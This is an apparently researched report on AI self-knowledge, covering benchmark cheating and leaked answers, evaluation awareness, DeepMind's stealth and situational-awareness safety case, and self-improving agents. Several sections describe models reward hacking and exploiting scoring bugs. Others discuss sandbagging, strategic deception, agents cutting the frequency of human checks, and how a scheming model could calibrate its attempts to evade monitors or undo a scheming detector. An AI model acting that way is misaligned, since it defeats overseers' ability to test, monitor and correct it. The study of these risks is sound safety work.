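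### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

Shortcuts are easiest to count when someone can check how a model reached its answer. BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark used to test the Budget Tracker, has an obvious weakness here, because agents search an internet that may contain leaked answers. After an investigation of evaluation awareness on the benchmark, Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions and corrected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

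| Model | Unintended solutions flagged by the improved check | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

All the corrections are smaller than one percentage point, and they cover unintended solutions in general, including any that involved no recognition of the test. Recognition can therefore account for at most 0.24 points of the original Opus 4.6 scores, apart from any shortcuts that the improved check also missed.

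A shortcut does not always raise a model's score, because the model may be able to find the answer without it. Anthropic marked the single agents' flagged answers as wrong, but for the groups of agents it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. Opus 4.6 then answered eight of its 11 questions correctly by proper research, so the shortcuts had added little to its score. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 answers remained correct. Marking every shortcut as a failure would have understated what both models could do.

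### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

Shortcuts had a far larger effect on an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Forecasters use this measure to project AI progress.

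METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
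| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving two properly, failing three and cheating on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the five cheating attempts, the rate is two out of five, or 40%, and they have only half as much data.

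None of these figures shows what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. It might have solved most of the five tasks, as Opus 4.6 did with its leaked questions, or none of them. Leaving out the cheating removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the best available at the time.

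METR also observed substantial situational awareness in the model, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but does not say that this caused the cheating. It believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, as well as on the model's own tendencies. A model can also exploit a bug without recognising a test. For example, the payroll agent could have written code to satisfy a few fixed payslips in a customer's own checks.

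Models that are more aware of being tested do not always cheat more. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in tests by Gray Swan, a startup that assesses AI risks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

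GPT-6.2 Astra may be more honest, or it may recognise scenarios built to catch cheating. Experiments with Fable 5.2 give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In almost every environment of a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of about zero. But Fable 5.2 still exploited unintended flaws in the scoring of a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

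## Can developers keep the useful self-knowledge without the kind that enables deception?

A developer might want an agent that knows which repairs it tends to get wrong and how many tool calls it has left, but can't tell when it is taking a test. The four kinds of self-knowledge differ in how much they help with ordinary work, and in what a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could do with them:

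| Kind of self-knowledge | Tasks it helps | Evidence that it helps | Risk it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Declining or delegating jobs, asking for help, choosing what to practise | Fairly strong | Attempting only the harmful acts likely to succeed; sandbagging to a chosen score |
| Remaining resources | Finishing long jobs within a limit | Moderate | Budgeting for a long covert project |
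| Identity and inner workings | Calling or briefing copies of itself, explaining its own behaviour | Weak | Recognising and weakening the systems that monitor it |
| Situation | Taking care where mistakes have real effects, understanding what a task is for | Weak, and hard to separate from higher scores | Behaving well only when someone is watching |

The evidence that self-knowledge is useful is strongest for models' knowledge of their own abilities, because researchers have held skill nearly fixed and still seen better results. Small models that learned which mathematics questions to pass to a larger one did better than if they had chosen at random. Models without such training judge their own abilities much less accurately, and some of what looks like self-knowledge is knowledge of which tasks are hard for any model. The same self-knowledge creates the risk, because a model that can tell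 which repairs it will fail may also be able to tell which acts of sabotage it will fail, and avoid them.

Giving models a running count of tool calls, so that they know what resources remain, helped most in software repair. The count came with advice that may explain part of the gain, so the evidence that it's useful is only moderate. The risk looks small. A model that planned to spread sabotage over several weeks would need to know what resources it had, but a count of tool calls doesn't show who is monitoring it.

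A model needs to know its own identity for a few tasks, such as writing a program that calls the model itself. The evidence is weak on how often such tasks arise, and on whether introspection has practical uses. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a test that illustrates the risk, in which a model reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the system that detects scheming. A misaligned model that recognised the code as a monitor for models like itself would have a reason to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

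Models' control over their own internal activity could be another risk. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word appeared more strongly in the network's activity when he told the models to think about it. A model with much stronger control might be able to hide something from developers who monitor that activity, though the experiment did not test this.

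Knowledge of the situation has legitimate uses too. An agent about to delete 10,000 customer records should know whether the database is live or a practice copy. OpenAI's agents also made safer decisions when researchers told them what a test was about. But most of the other evidence concerns test scores, which can change while a model's ordinary work stays the same. A model would also need knowledge of its situation to behave well only during tests.

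### Can a developer hide the situation from a capable model?

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short essay, argues that developers can do little to limit a model's knowledge of its situation outside tests and a few special cases. A model works better when it knows more about its surroundings, so people have a strong incentive to tell it more. A programmer who gives a coding agent a whole project and its history gets better help, but the files may also show whose project it is and whether anyone uses it. The essay lists some ways to limit what a model knows, such as leaving out context, supplying false information or altering the model's internal activity.

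Withholding a fact from a capable model doesn't stop the model from working it out. Its training data describes how developers test language models, and its tasks contain clues to whether it is being tested, such as file names, dates and whether a customer's complaint sounds real. Piecing these together takes the same skill as debugging a program, so a developer who weakened that skill would also make the model worse at its job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes transcripts in which the model indicated that it was in a synthetic environment.

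Knowing that the customer database is live makes the agent careful with real records. The same knowledge would also let a deceptive agent recognize that it was no longer in a practice environment. A developer could tell the agent to treat every database as live, but it would then waste time asking permission to delete practice data.

The opposing view is that developers can supply some facts while withholding others. A harness can show an agent that it has 12 tool calls left, or that it usually fails at device drivers, without mentioning training or testing. This works only if the harness presents the same information in tests and in real use, because an agent could recognize a test by a counter that appeared only in tests.

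### Memory is easier to withhold than general knowledge

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) makes the best case for selective withholding. Episodic memory is an agent's memory of events it took part in, as opposed to general facts. DeChant argues that an agent without it can have only very limited situational awareness, because it doesn't know what it has done or where it has worked. With it, the agent could plan better and learn about its own limits from past successes and failures.

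An agent with memory could also learn when safety audits take place and what they cover. Memory would help it sustain long deceptions, which require keeping track of what it has done and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad gave the model room to think as well as a simple form of memory, so the result is weak evidence that memory itself increases deception.

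But an agent's history is also unusually easy to control. It isn't public, and a developer who stores it separately from the model can choose which parts the agent sees. Other information is harder to withhold, because developers can't yet reliably delete facts from a model's weights and an agent with internet access can look up anything public.

Suppose an agent has a file on its last 200 jobs, 12 of which were audits that took place on the first Monday of each month. With the whole file, it could work out which days it needed to behave well. The developer could delete the audit records and turn the other 188 into a table of success rates for each kind of job. The agent would know what it was good at without knowing the audit schedule, but it would also lose details that might help, such as why a job like its current one failed in March.

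DeChant proposes four rules for agents' memories. People should be able to read them, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them. An agent that could edit its memories might report better performance than it achieved. DeChant accepts that storing memories separately could limit their usefulness, since human memories seem to draw on many parts of the brain at once.

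### What would withholding cost?

The software repairs suggest that withholding resource counts lowers performance by up to 18.6 percentage points. This estimate is high because the agent without the count also lacked the advice. Withholding an accurate count can even help, as it did with Cognition's coding agent.

Filtering training data is a more drastic measure, because it would remove knowledge of language models in general. Neither DeChant nor the essay on situational awareness estimates how much less capable this would make a model. To measure it, a developer could train two models on equal amounts of text, one of them without any documents about language models, and compare their performance. The difference would probably be small on contracts or medical questions, larger on programs that call a language model, and largest on AI research. The developer would also need to check whether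 the filtered model could still recognise tests from clues in its work, since filtering would then have removed useful knowledge without achieving its purpose.

### A safety argument from what models can't do

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a safety argument on the weakness of current models in this area. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, use "scheming" to mean knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. Their argument runs like this:

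1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs basic situational awareness and also the stealth of a highly skilled human, roughly the best one in 20.
2. Tests show that a particular model lacks at least one of these.
3. That model is therefore almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it has bad goals.

The premise about stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Companies review employees' code and monitor security, and this has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. If developers supervise AI systems at least as closely, a model should need similar skill to escape notice. Phuong and colleagues concede that differences between AI systems and people could make this estimate wrong. *DeepMind safety case review* notes that an argument from inability avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's goals are good.

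In each of the eleven tests of situational awareness, an agent works on a simulated computer toward a goal that a setting blocks. The agent can edit its own settings, but nobody tells it about the obstacle. In one test, it must write something longer than its output limit allows. In another, a human has to approve its work every few actions, and the agent must make these checks less frequent. The agent passes a test if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts.

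The five stealth tests give the agent an official task, a secret task and a monitor to evade. For example, an assistant that writes to-do lists must make its user miss a meeting without leaving evidence. To pass, a model has to perform as well as the better half of the people who tried the same test. The argument treats a model as dangerous when it matches the best one in 20, so a model should stop qualifying as safe well before then. The researchers tell the agents to be stealthy, so the tests measure ability, not inclination.

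The argument holds as long as a model passes fewer than nine of the eleven awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues applied it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Google DeepMind later repeated the tests on two newer models:

| | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
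| Best results among the seven models | 3 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Almost 100% success on three tests that no earlier model solved consistently | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Level at which the argument fails | 9 of 11 | 4 of 5 |

On four of the awareness tests, none of the seven original models ever succeeded. They usually failed because they didn't notice the limit or didn't try changing their settings. When the researchers told them about the relevant settings, their success rates rose sharply, which suggests they mainly lacked the knowledge and could act on it once they had it.

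The models were better at some kinds of stealth than others. In one test, people chose between two job applicants with the help of an assistant that secretly favoured the weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro got people to make the wrong choice without arousing suspicion 45% and 43% of the time, compared with 32% for human saboteurs, although these differences could be due to chance. Models struggled more on tasks that needed a long plan, such as covering up the missed meeting. The published table also includes a pass for Deep Think on a third stealth test, which is not counted in the text, but no model passed more than two.

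The results have some weaknesses. Only five people provided the human score on some tests, and the researchers tuned their prompts for Gemini, so they may have underestimated the other models. They also took no precautions against sandbagging. A model with enough situational awareness might recognise a stealth test and fail it on purpose, so low stealth scores become harder to trust as situational awareness improves. Google DeepMind did look for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro and found none.

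### How long can the argument last?

Google DeepMind has already relied on this argument. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but the company judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported the near-perfect results in the table, on the tests of output length, context size and the frequency of human checks. The best success rates among the seven original models had been 1%, 0% and 15%. The document gives no total for Gemini 3.1 Pro and calls its performance on the other tests inconsistent. If the model also passed the three tests that earlier models had passed, its total would be six, three short of the nine at which the awareness half of the argument fails. Google DeepMind's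 *Model cards* lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, so this result is probably out of date.

The test on output length resembles ordinary work, because anyone who asks an agent for a long report would want it to notice a limit that cuts the report short. The test on human checks requires a similar search through the settings, but success leaves the agent with less supervision. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered both, which supports the view that training can't easily produce one skill without the other. Developers can still control how the agent uses these skills, for instance by letting it change its output limit while locking the setting for human checks.

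If this kind of awareness is useful, developers have a commercial reason to improve it, and the argument will soon depend on stealth alone. Phuong and colleagues expect models to improve at situational awareness soon. Customers don't pay for stealth itself, but they do pay for some of the skills it requires. Poor strategic reasoning and long-term planning held back the models in these tests, and they also limit what agents can do in ordinary jobs. Stealth had not clearly improved by February 2026, so the argument could still be used for some time, but probably not for as long as if neither ability had ordinary uses.

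Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a combined level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, which may include examining the model's inclinations and the defences against it. If internal use is too risky, the company will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) likewise treats weak deception abilities as one part of a broader case, alongside a lack of consistent dangerous goals.

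### Poor self-knowledge as a safeguard

Overconfidence makes agents worse at their jobs, but Barkan and colleagues point out that it also limits some current risks, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 test questions, believes it can solve 80 and wants to score 40. It tries 50 questions, expecting to get 80% of them right, and deliberately fails the rest. It gets only 60% right and scores 30. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough for testers to notice.

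This protection may not last, because the model could hit its target knowing only its true average success rate, and general overconfidence is fairly easy to correct.

Evading a monitor or carrying out a cyberattack requires finer judgement, because a single failure can expose the whole plan. Suppose a model sees 20 chances to get past a monitor, only five of which would work, and it loses its access the first time it fails. If it picks one at random, it has a one-in-four chance of succeeding. If it knows exactly which attempts it can pull off, it can take all five. Self-knowledge could therefore help a scheming model more than one doing routine repairs. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly and recommend continued testing.

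### Self-knowledge and honesty

Leaving models ignorant of their limits would also create safety risks. Someone who relied on Gemini 3 Pro's inflated estimates of its software repairs would be badly misled even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone. A model needs accurate information about its uncertainty and mistakes to report them honestly. Lindsey suggests that better introspection could make a model's explanations of its behaviour more reliable, and considers it more speculative that introspection would help with deception.

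Accurate self-knowledge still doesn't guarantee honest reports, since training may discourage a model from admitting to misconduct. Developers can reward accurate confidence estimates, as some of the training experiments did, but this works only where someone can later check the outcome.

DeChant's rules for memory would help, because people could compare what an agent says with a record it can't edit. If the payroll agent reported that it tested its repair on 40 employees' payslips, the record would show whether it ran the test and how many payslips were wrong.

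## How should this change forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters often project AI progress by extending a trend in measured performance. Whether they should adjust that projection for self-knowledge depends on how self-knowledge relates to the rest of a system's ability. There are three main hypotheses:

| Self-knowledge is... | What we would expect to see | What a forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
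| a by-product of general ability | It improves whenever general ability does, and training it separately adds little | Ignore it |
| a modest separate contributor | It can lag behind general ability, and improving it adds a few percentage points | Adjust the forecast only if its pace changes |
| a bottleneck | Progress slows while it lags, then jumps once it improves | Allow for a sudden rise |

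General capability rose steeply through 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's usual counting method gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, about six times as long, though METR doesn't consider that figure robust. Meanwhile, researchers kept finding gaps in models' self-knowledge. Agents remained badly overconfident about their repairs, and frontier models described their own tendencies hardly better than smaller models. These tests differ too much to show a trend, so self-knowledge may have improved slowly without anyone measuring it.

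Capability has risen steeply, but self-knowledge has improved much less clearly than it should have if it were simply a by-product of capability. The steep rise also suggests that self-knowledge isn't a bottleneck on capability in general. Harnesses may have made up for the lack of self-knowledge with counters, tests and separate evaluators, but that would mean developers can work around the bottleneck. The bottleneck could also appear only on much longer tasks, though nobody can check this against today's results.

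The evidence best fits the hypothesis that self-knowledge contributes modestly to capability. Small models answered more questions correctly once they learned which ones to delegate. MAPR improved mathematics scores, although the gain shrank from 7.0 points to 3.8 as the models grew. If self-knowledge contributes only this much, general capability could easily rise without it.

### What is it worth to notice an error?

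A modest contributor could still become important on long tasks. As an illustration, take again the agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and completes 36% of its 50-step tasks, because any uncorrected error ruins the task. This time, suppose its corrections can fail too. It notices half of its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the usual 98% chance of success. Its success rate per step is then

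p = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.9898,

and it completes 60% of the tasks. The task length that it completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, which rises from about 34 steps to 68.

The same formula gives the effect of noticing more errors:

| Share of errors noticed | Success on 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 34 steps |
| Half | 60% | 68 steps |
| Three-quarters | 77% | 130 steps |
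| Nine-tenths | 89% | 293 steps |
| All | 98% | about 1,730 steps |

Most of the possible gain comes as an agent gets close to noticing all of its errors. An agent that noticed every error could handle tasks 50 times as long, the kind of jump that the bottleneck hypothesis predicts. Current agents seem far from that point. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers that judged finished software repairs could barely tell good repairs from bad ones.

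The example assumes that errors are independent, that retries use no extra resources and that the agent raises no false alarms. False alarms reduce the larger gains most. If the agent that notices half of its errors also redoes a tenth of its correct steps, and gets 2% of those wrong the second time, its success rate on 50 steps falls from 60% to 54%. If it redoes half of its correct steps, it is no better than an agent that chooses steps to retry at random, and its success rate falls back to 36%. For the agent that notices every error, redoing a tenth of the correct steps cuts the length from about 1,730 steps to 293. This problem occurs in practice. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluators count spoiled answers as well as repaired ones.

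Errors are often not independent either. An agent that misread the instructions will probably misread them again. If retries work only half the time, the agent completes 47% of its 50-step tasks, and the task length it completes half the time falls from 68 steps to 46. Errors can also make later errors more common. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which this happened to models that answered without extended reasoning, while Qwen3, using extended reasoning, stayed fairly stable. A failed attempt left in the context window might therefore make later errors somewhat more likely, even after the agent has corrected it.

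Retries add little work only if the agent notices its errors promptly. In the original example, it retries one step in a hundred. If it instead checks its work only at the end, notices half of its failures and restarts those tasks from the beginning, it completes 48% of tasks and does about a third more work. Retrying can't fix some errors, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

Real agents have shown a roughly constant failure rate, like the one in the example. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord takes the fit as indirect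 evidence that those agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. But Ord points out that the group included people of different skill levels, which would produce a slower decline even if each person had a constant risk of failure.

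### Counting the same gain twice

In the example, noticing half of its errors doubles the length of task an agent can handle, but a forecaster shouldn't simply add a doubling to the trend. METR's time horizon depends on whether the agent eventually succeeds, so it already includes the benefit of any errors that the agent catches along the way. Kwa and colleagues attribute some of the past growth in time horizons to "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". They also sorted a sample of failed attempts by cause:

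| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failures) | o1 (32 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Bad planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. But the fall in repeated actions is large, which suggests that models got better at recognising when something hadn't worked. This kind of self-knowledge may well be a by-product of general ability, even if accurate self-description isn't. The rise in early abandonment shows that being more willing to change course doesn't always help.

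Suppose, again for illustration, that a time horizon doubles twice a year and that better error-catching accounts for a quarter of a doubling each year. Over two years, the trend gives four doublings, a 16-fold increase. That already includes half a doubling from error-catching, so a forecaster who adds another half for it counts the same progress twice and gets a 23-fold increase. The forecast should change only if the pace of progress changes. If error-catching began to contribute half a doubling a year, the increase would be 23-fold. If it stopped improving, the increase would be only 11-fold, so a forecaster who believes self-knowledge has stalled may have reason to lower the forecast.

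A single breakthrough in self-knowledge would raise the whole trend line once without making it steeper. One extra doubling would bring every later milestone forward by one doubling time, so the breakthrough would save less time the faster general capability is growing. It would save about seven months at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, but less than five months at the 143-day doubling time they found for models released in 2024.

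It would be hard to see any of this in the trend. The margin of error on the 207-day doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days, or roughly 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year, and a change of a quarter of a doubling would fit well within it. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon also changed by more than four doublings depending on how METR counted its cheating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress could therefore seem to speed up or slow down as models' horizons pass through that range.

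Measuring the change directly would be more informative. Researchers could give successive models the same long tasks and record how many of its own errors each model notices and how many correct steps it needlessly redoes. A forecaster could then use those figures in a calculation like the one above.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-knowledge might matter more to forecasts if it helped AI systems improve themselves, because each improvement could make the next one easier. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need self-knowledge to improve themselves effectively. An agent has to assess its abilities, decide what to learn and reflect on how well its learning is going, but existing agents mostly follow fixed procedures that people designed. If this is right, a lack of self-knowledge could limit self-improvement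 even if it doesn't limit performance on ordinary tasks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to a theoretical "Gödel machine", which changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Their system relies on tests instead of proofs:

1. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one to modify, favouring those with high scores and few successful descendants.
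2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code, a record of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real software repairs, and Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was probably smaller because the system had picked the best agent partly for doing well on those 50 tasks.

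The underlying models' weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from the harness. For example, the agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and began making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
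| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Searching widely mattered most, since the system achieved almost nothing without the archive. The system still achieved about three-fifths of the full gain when the starting agent made every change, which prevented improved agents from using their new skills to make further improvements. The rest of the gain seems to have come from agents getting better at modifying code. This is self-improvement, but it doesn't require a self-model, because an agent that gets better at editing code can also edit its own code better.

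The system used information about itself, but o1 supplied the diagnosis from outside. Every version in the table had this help, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed. A control could give o1 the code and failures of a different agent, much as Tomaszewski matched measurements to the wrong pairs of components.

Tests with other models provide some indirect evidence. The researchers developed the SWE-bench harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score even more, from 19.0% to 59.5%. That improvement can't have depended much on facts about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Polyglot harness, developed for o3-mini, improved the scores of two Claude models by only just over one percentage point each. It may have corrected weaknesses particular to o3-mini. Even so, trial and error could find such corrections without anything in the system representing the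 weaknesses.

### Can agents improve how they improve?

A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including one that changes its own tools during a task. The most relevant to Liu and van der Schaar's argument is in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where the agents can rewrite the procedure for choosing improvements, which was fixed in the original system.

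In programming, the new system improved about as much as the original, with its score on the whole of Polyglot rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did much better than the original at predicting which research papers a conference would accept. Its accuracy on that task rose from zero to 71%, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format. The agents roughly matched what human engineers achieved by adapting the original procedure to the task by hand, which reached 59%. The difference was not statistically significant.

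Some agents added a simple self-model to their harness by giving themselves a lasting memory and tracking their own performance. When the researchers moved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the part of the program that makes improvements accounted for nearly all the benefit. This is good evidence that agents can get better at improving agents. But the comparison covered the whole procedure, so tracking performance may have contributed a lot or very little.

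A more direct test comes from Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*. Their agents revise their own code over ten generations by studying records of earlier revisions, without seeing any benchmark results. Two lines of agents develop in parallel. These are the average success rates of the final agents on 120 software repairs:

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
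| Without the records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 76.2% | 86.7% |

Removing the records lowered performance by two or three percentage points, or only two to four repairs. Some of that loss may be unrelated to self-knowledge, because each line of agents also read the other line's records and copied useful tools from them. The researchers call for repeated searches to find out how consistent the gains are.

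They also swapped the finished harnesses between models. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 76% of the repairs with harnesses developed by GPT agents and 78% with those developed by DeepSeek agents. DeepSeek succeeded on 87% with its own harnesses and 84% with GPT's. If the agents had mainly been learning about their own strengths and weaknesses, we would expect each model to do best with its own harnesses. Many of the changes were tools that would help any programming agent, such as a text search that limits how much text it returns at once.

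### Models that write their own training data

The systems described so far changed only their harnesses. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had models produce material for changing their own weights. Qwen2.5-7B read a passage and wrote notes on its implications. The researchers trained a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to the most correct answers.

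| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| With the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| With GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% |
| With the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| With the model's rewritten versions of the passage, before reinforcement learning | 49.4% |
| With the model's rewritten versions, after reinforcement learning | 55.6% |

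Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points to the original method, but asking the model to rewrite the passage instead of listing implications added 9.7 points without reinforcement learning. The training usually helped with other prompts too, though it added only 2.5 points when the prompt asked for a longer list.

Qwen saw only the passage when it wrote its notes, with no description of its own weights. It could still have learned something about itself, because the reward depended on how well Qwen in particular learned from the notes. But notes from GPT-4.1 worked almost as well, so most of the skill may be in writing clear notes for any model. The researchers could test this by training an unrelated model on Qwen's notes. If that model learned as much as Qwen did, the notes were not tailored to Qwen.

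In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after reinforcement learning. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. With one set of settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight. It could therefore have done well by learning a single good set of settings, which would not require a self-model.

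Improvements can build on one another only if each survives the next change. When the model learned a series of passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this problem by keeping its old agents and leaving the models' weights unchanged, but that limited it to what a better harness could achieve. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't yet established self-accelerating improvement with their newer system either.

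Forecasters who expect AI research to speed itself up have little reason to include a jump from better self-knowledge. The agents did get better at modifying agents, which forecasters should take seriously, but most of the measured gain came from search, feedback and better tools. Forecasters would have reason to expect a jump if a system's gains grew from one round to the next and shrank sharply when researchers replaced its records of itself with another system's.
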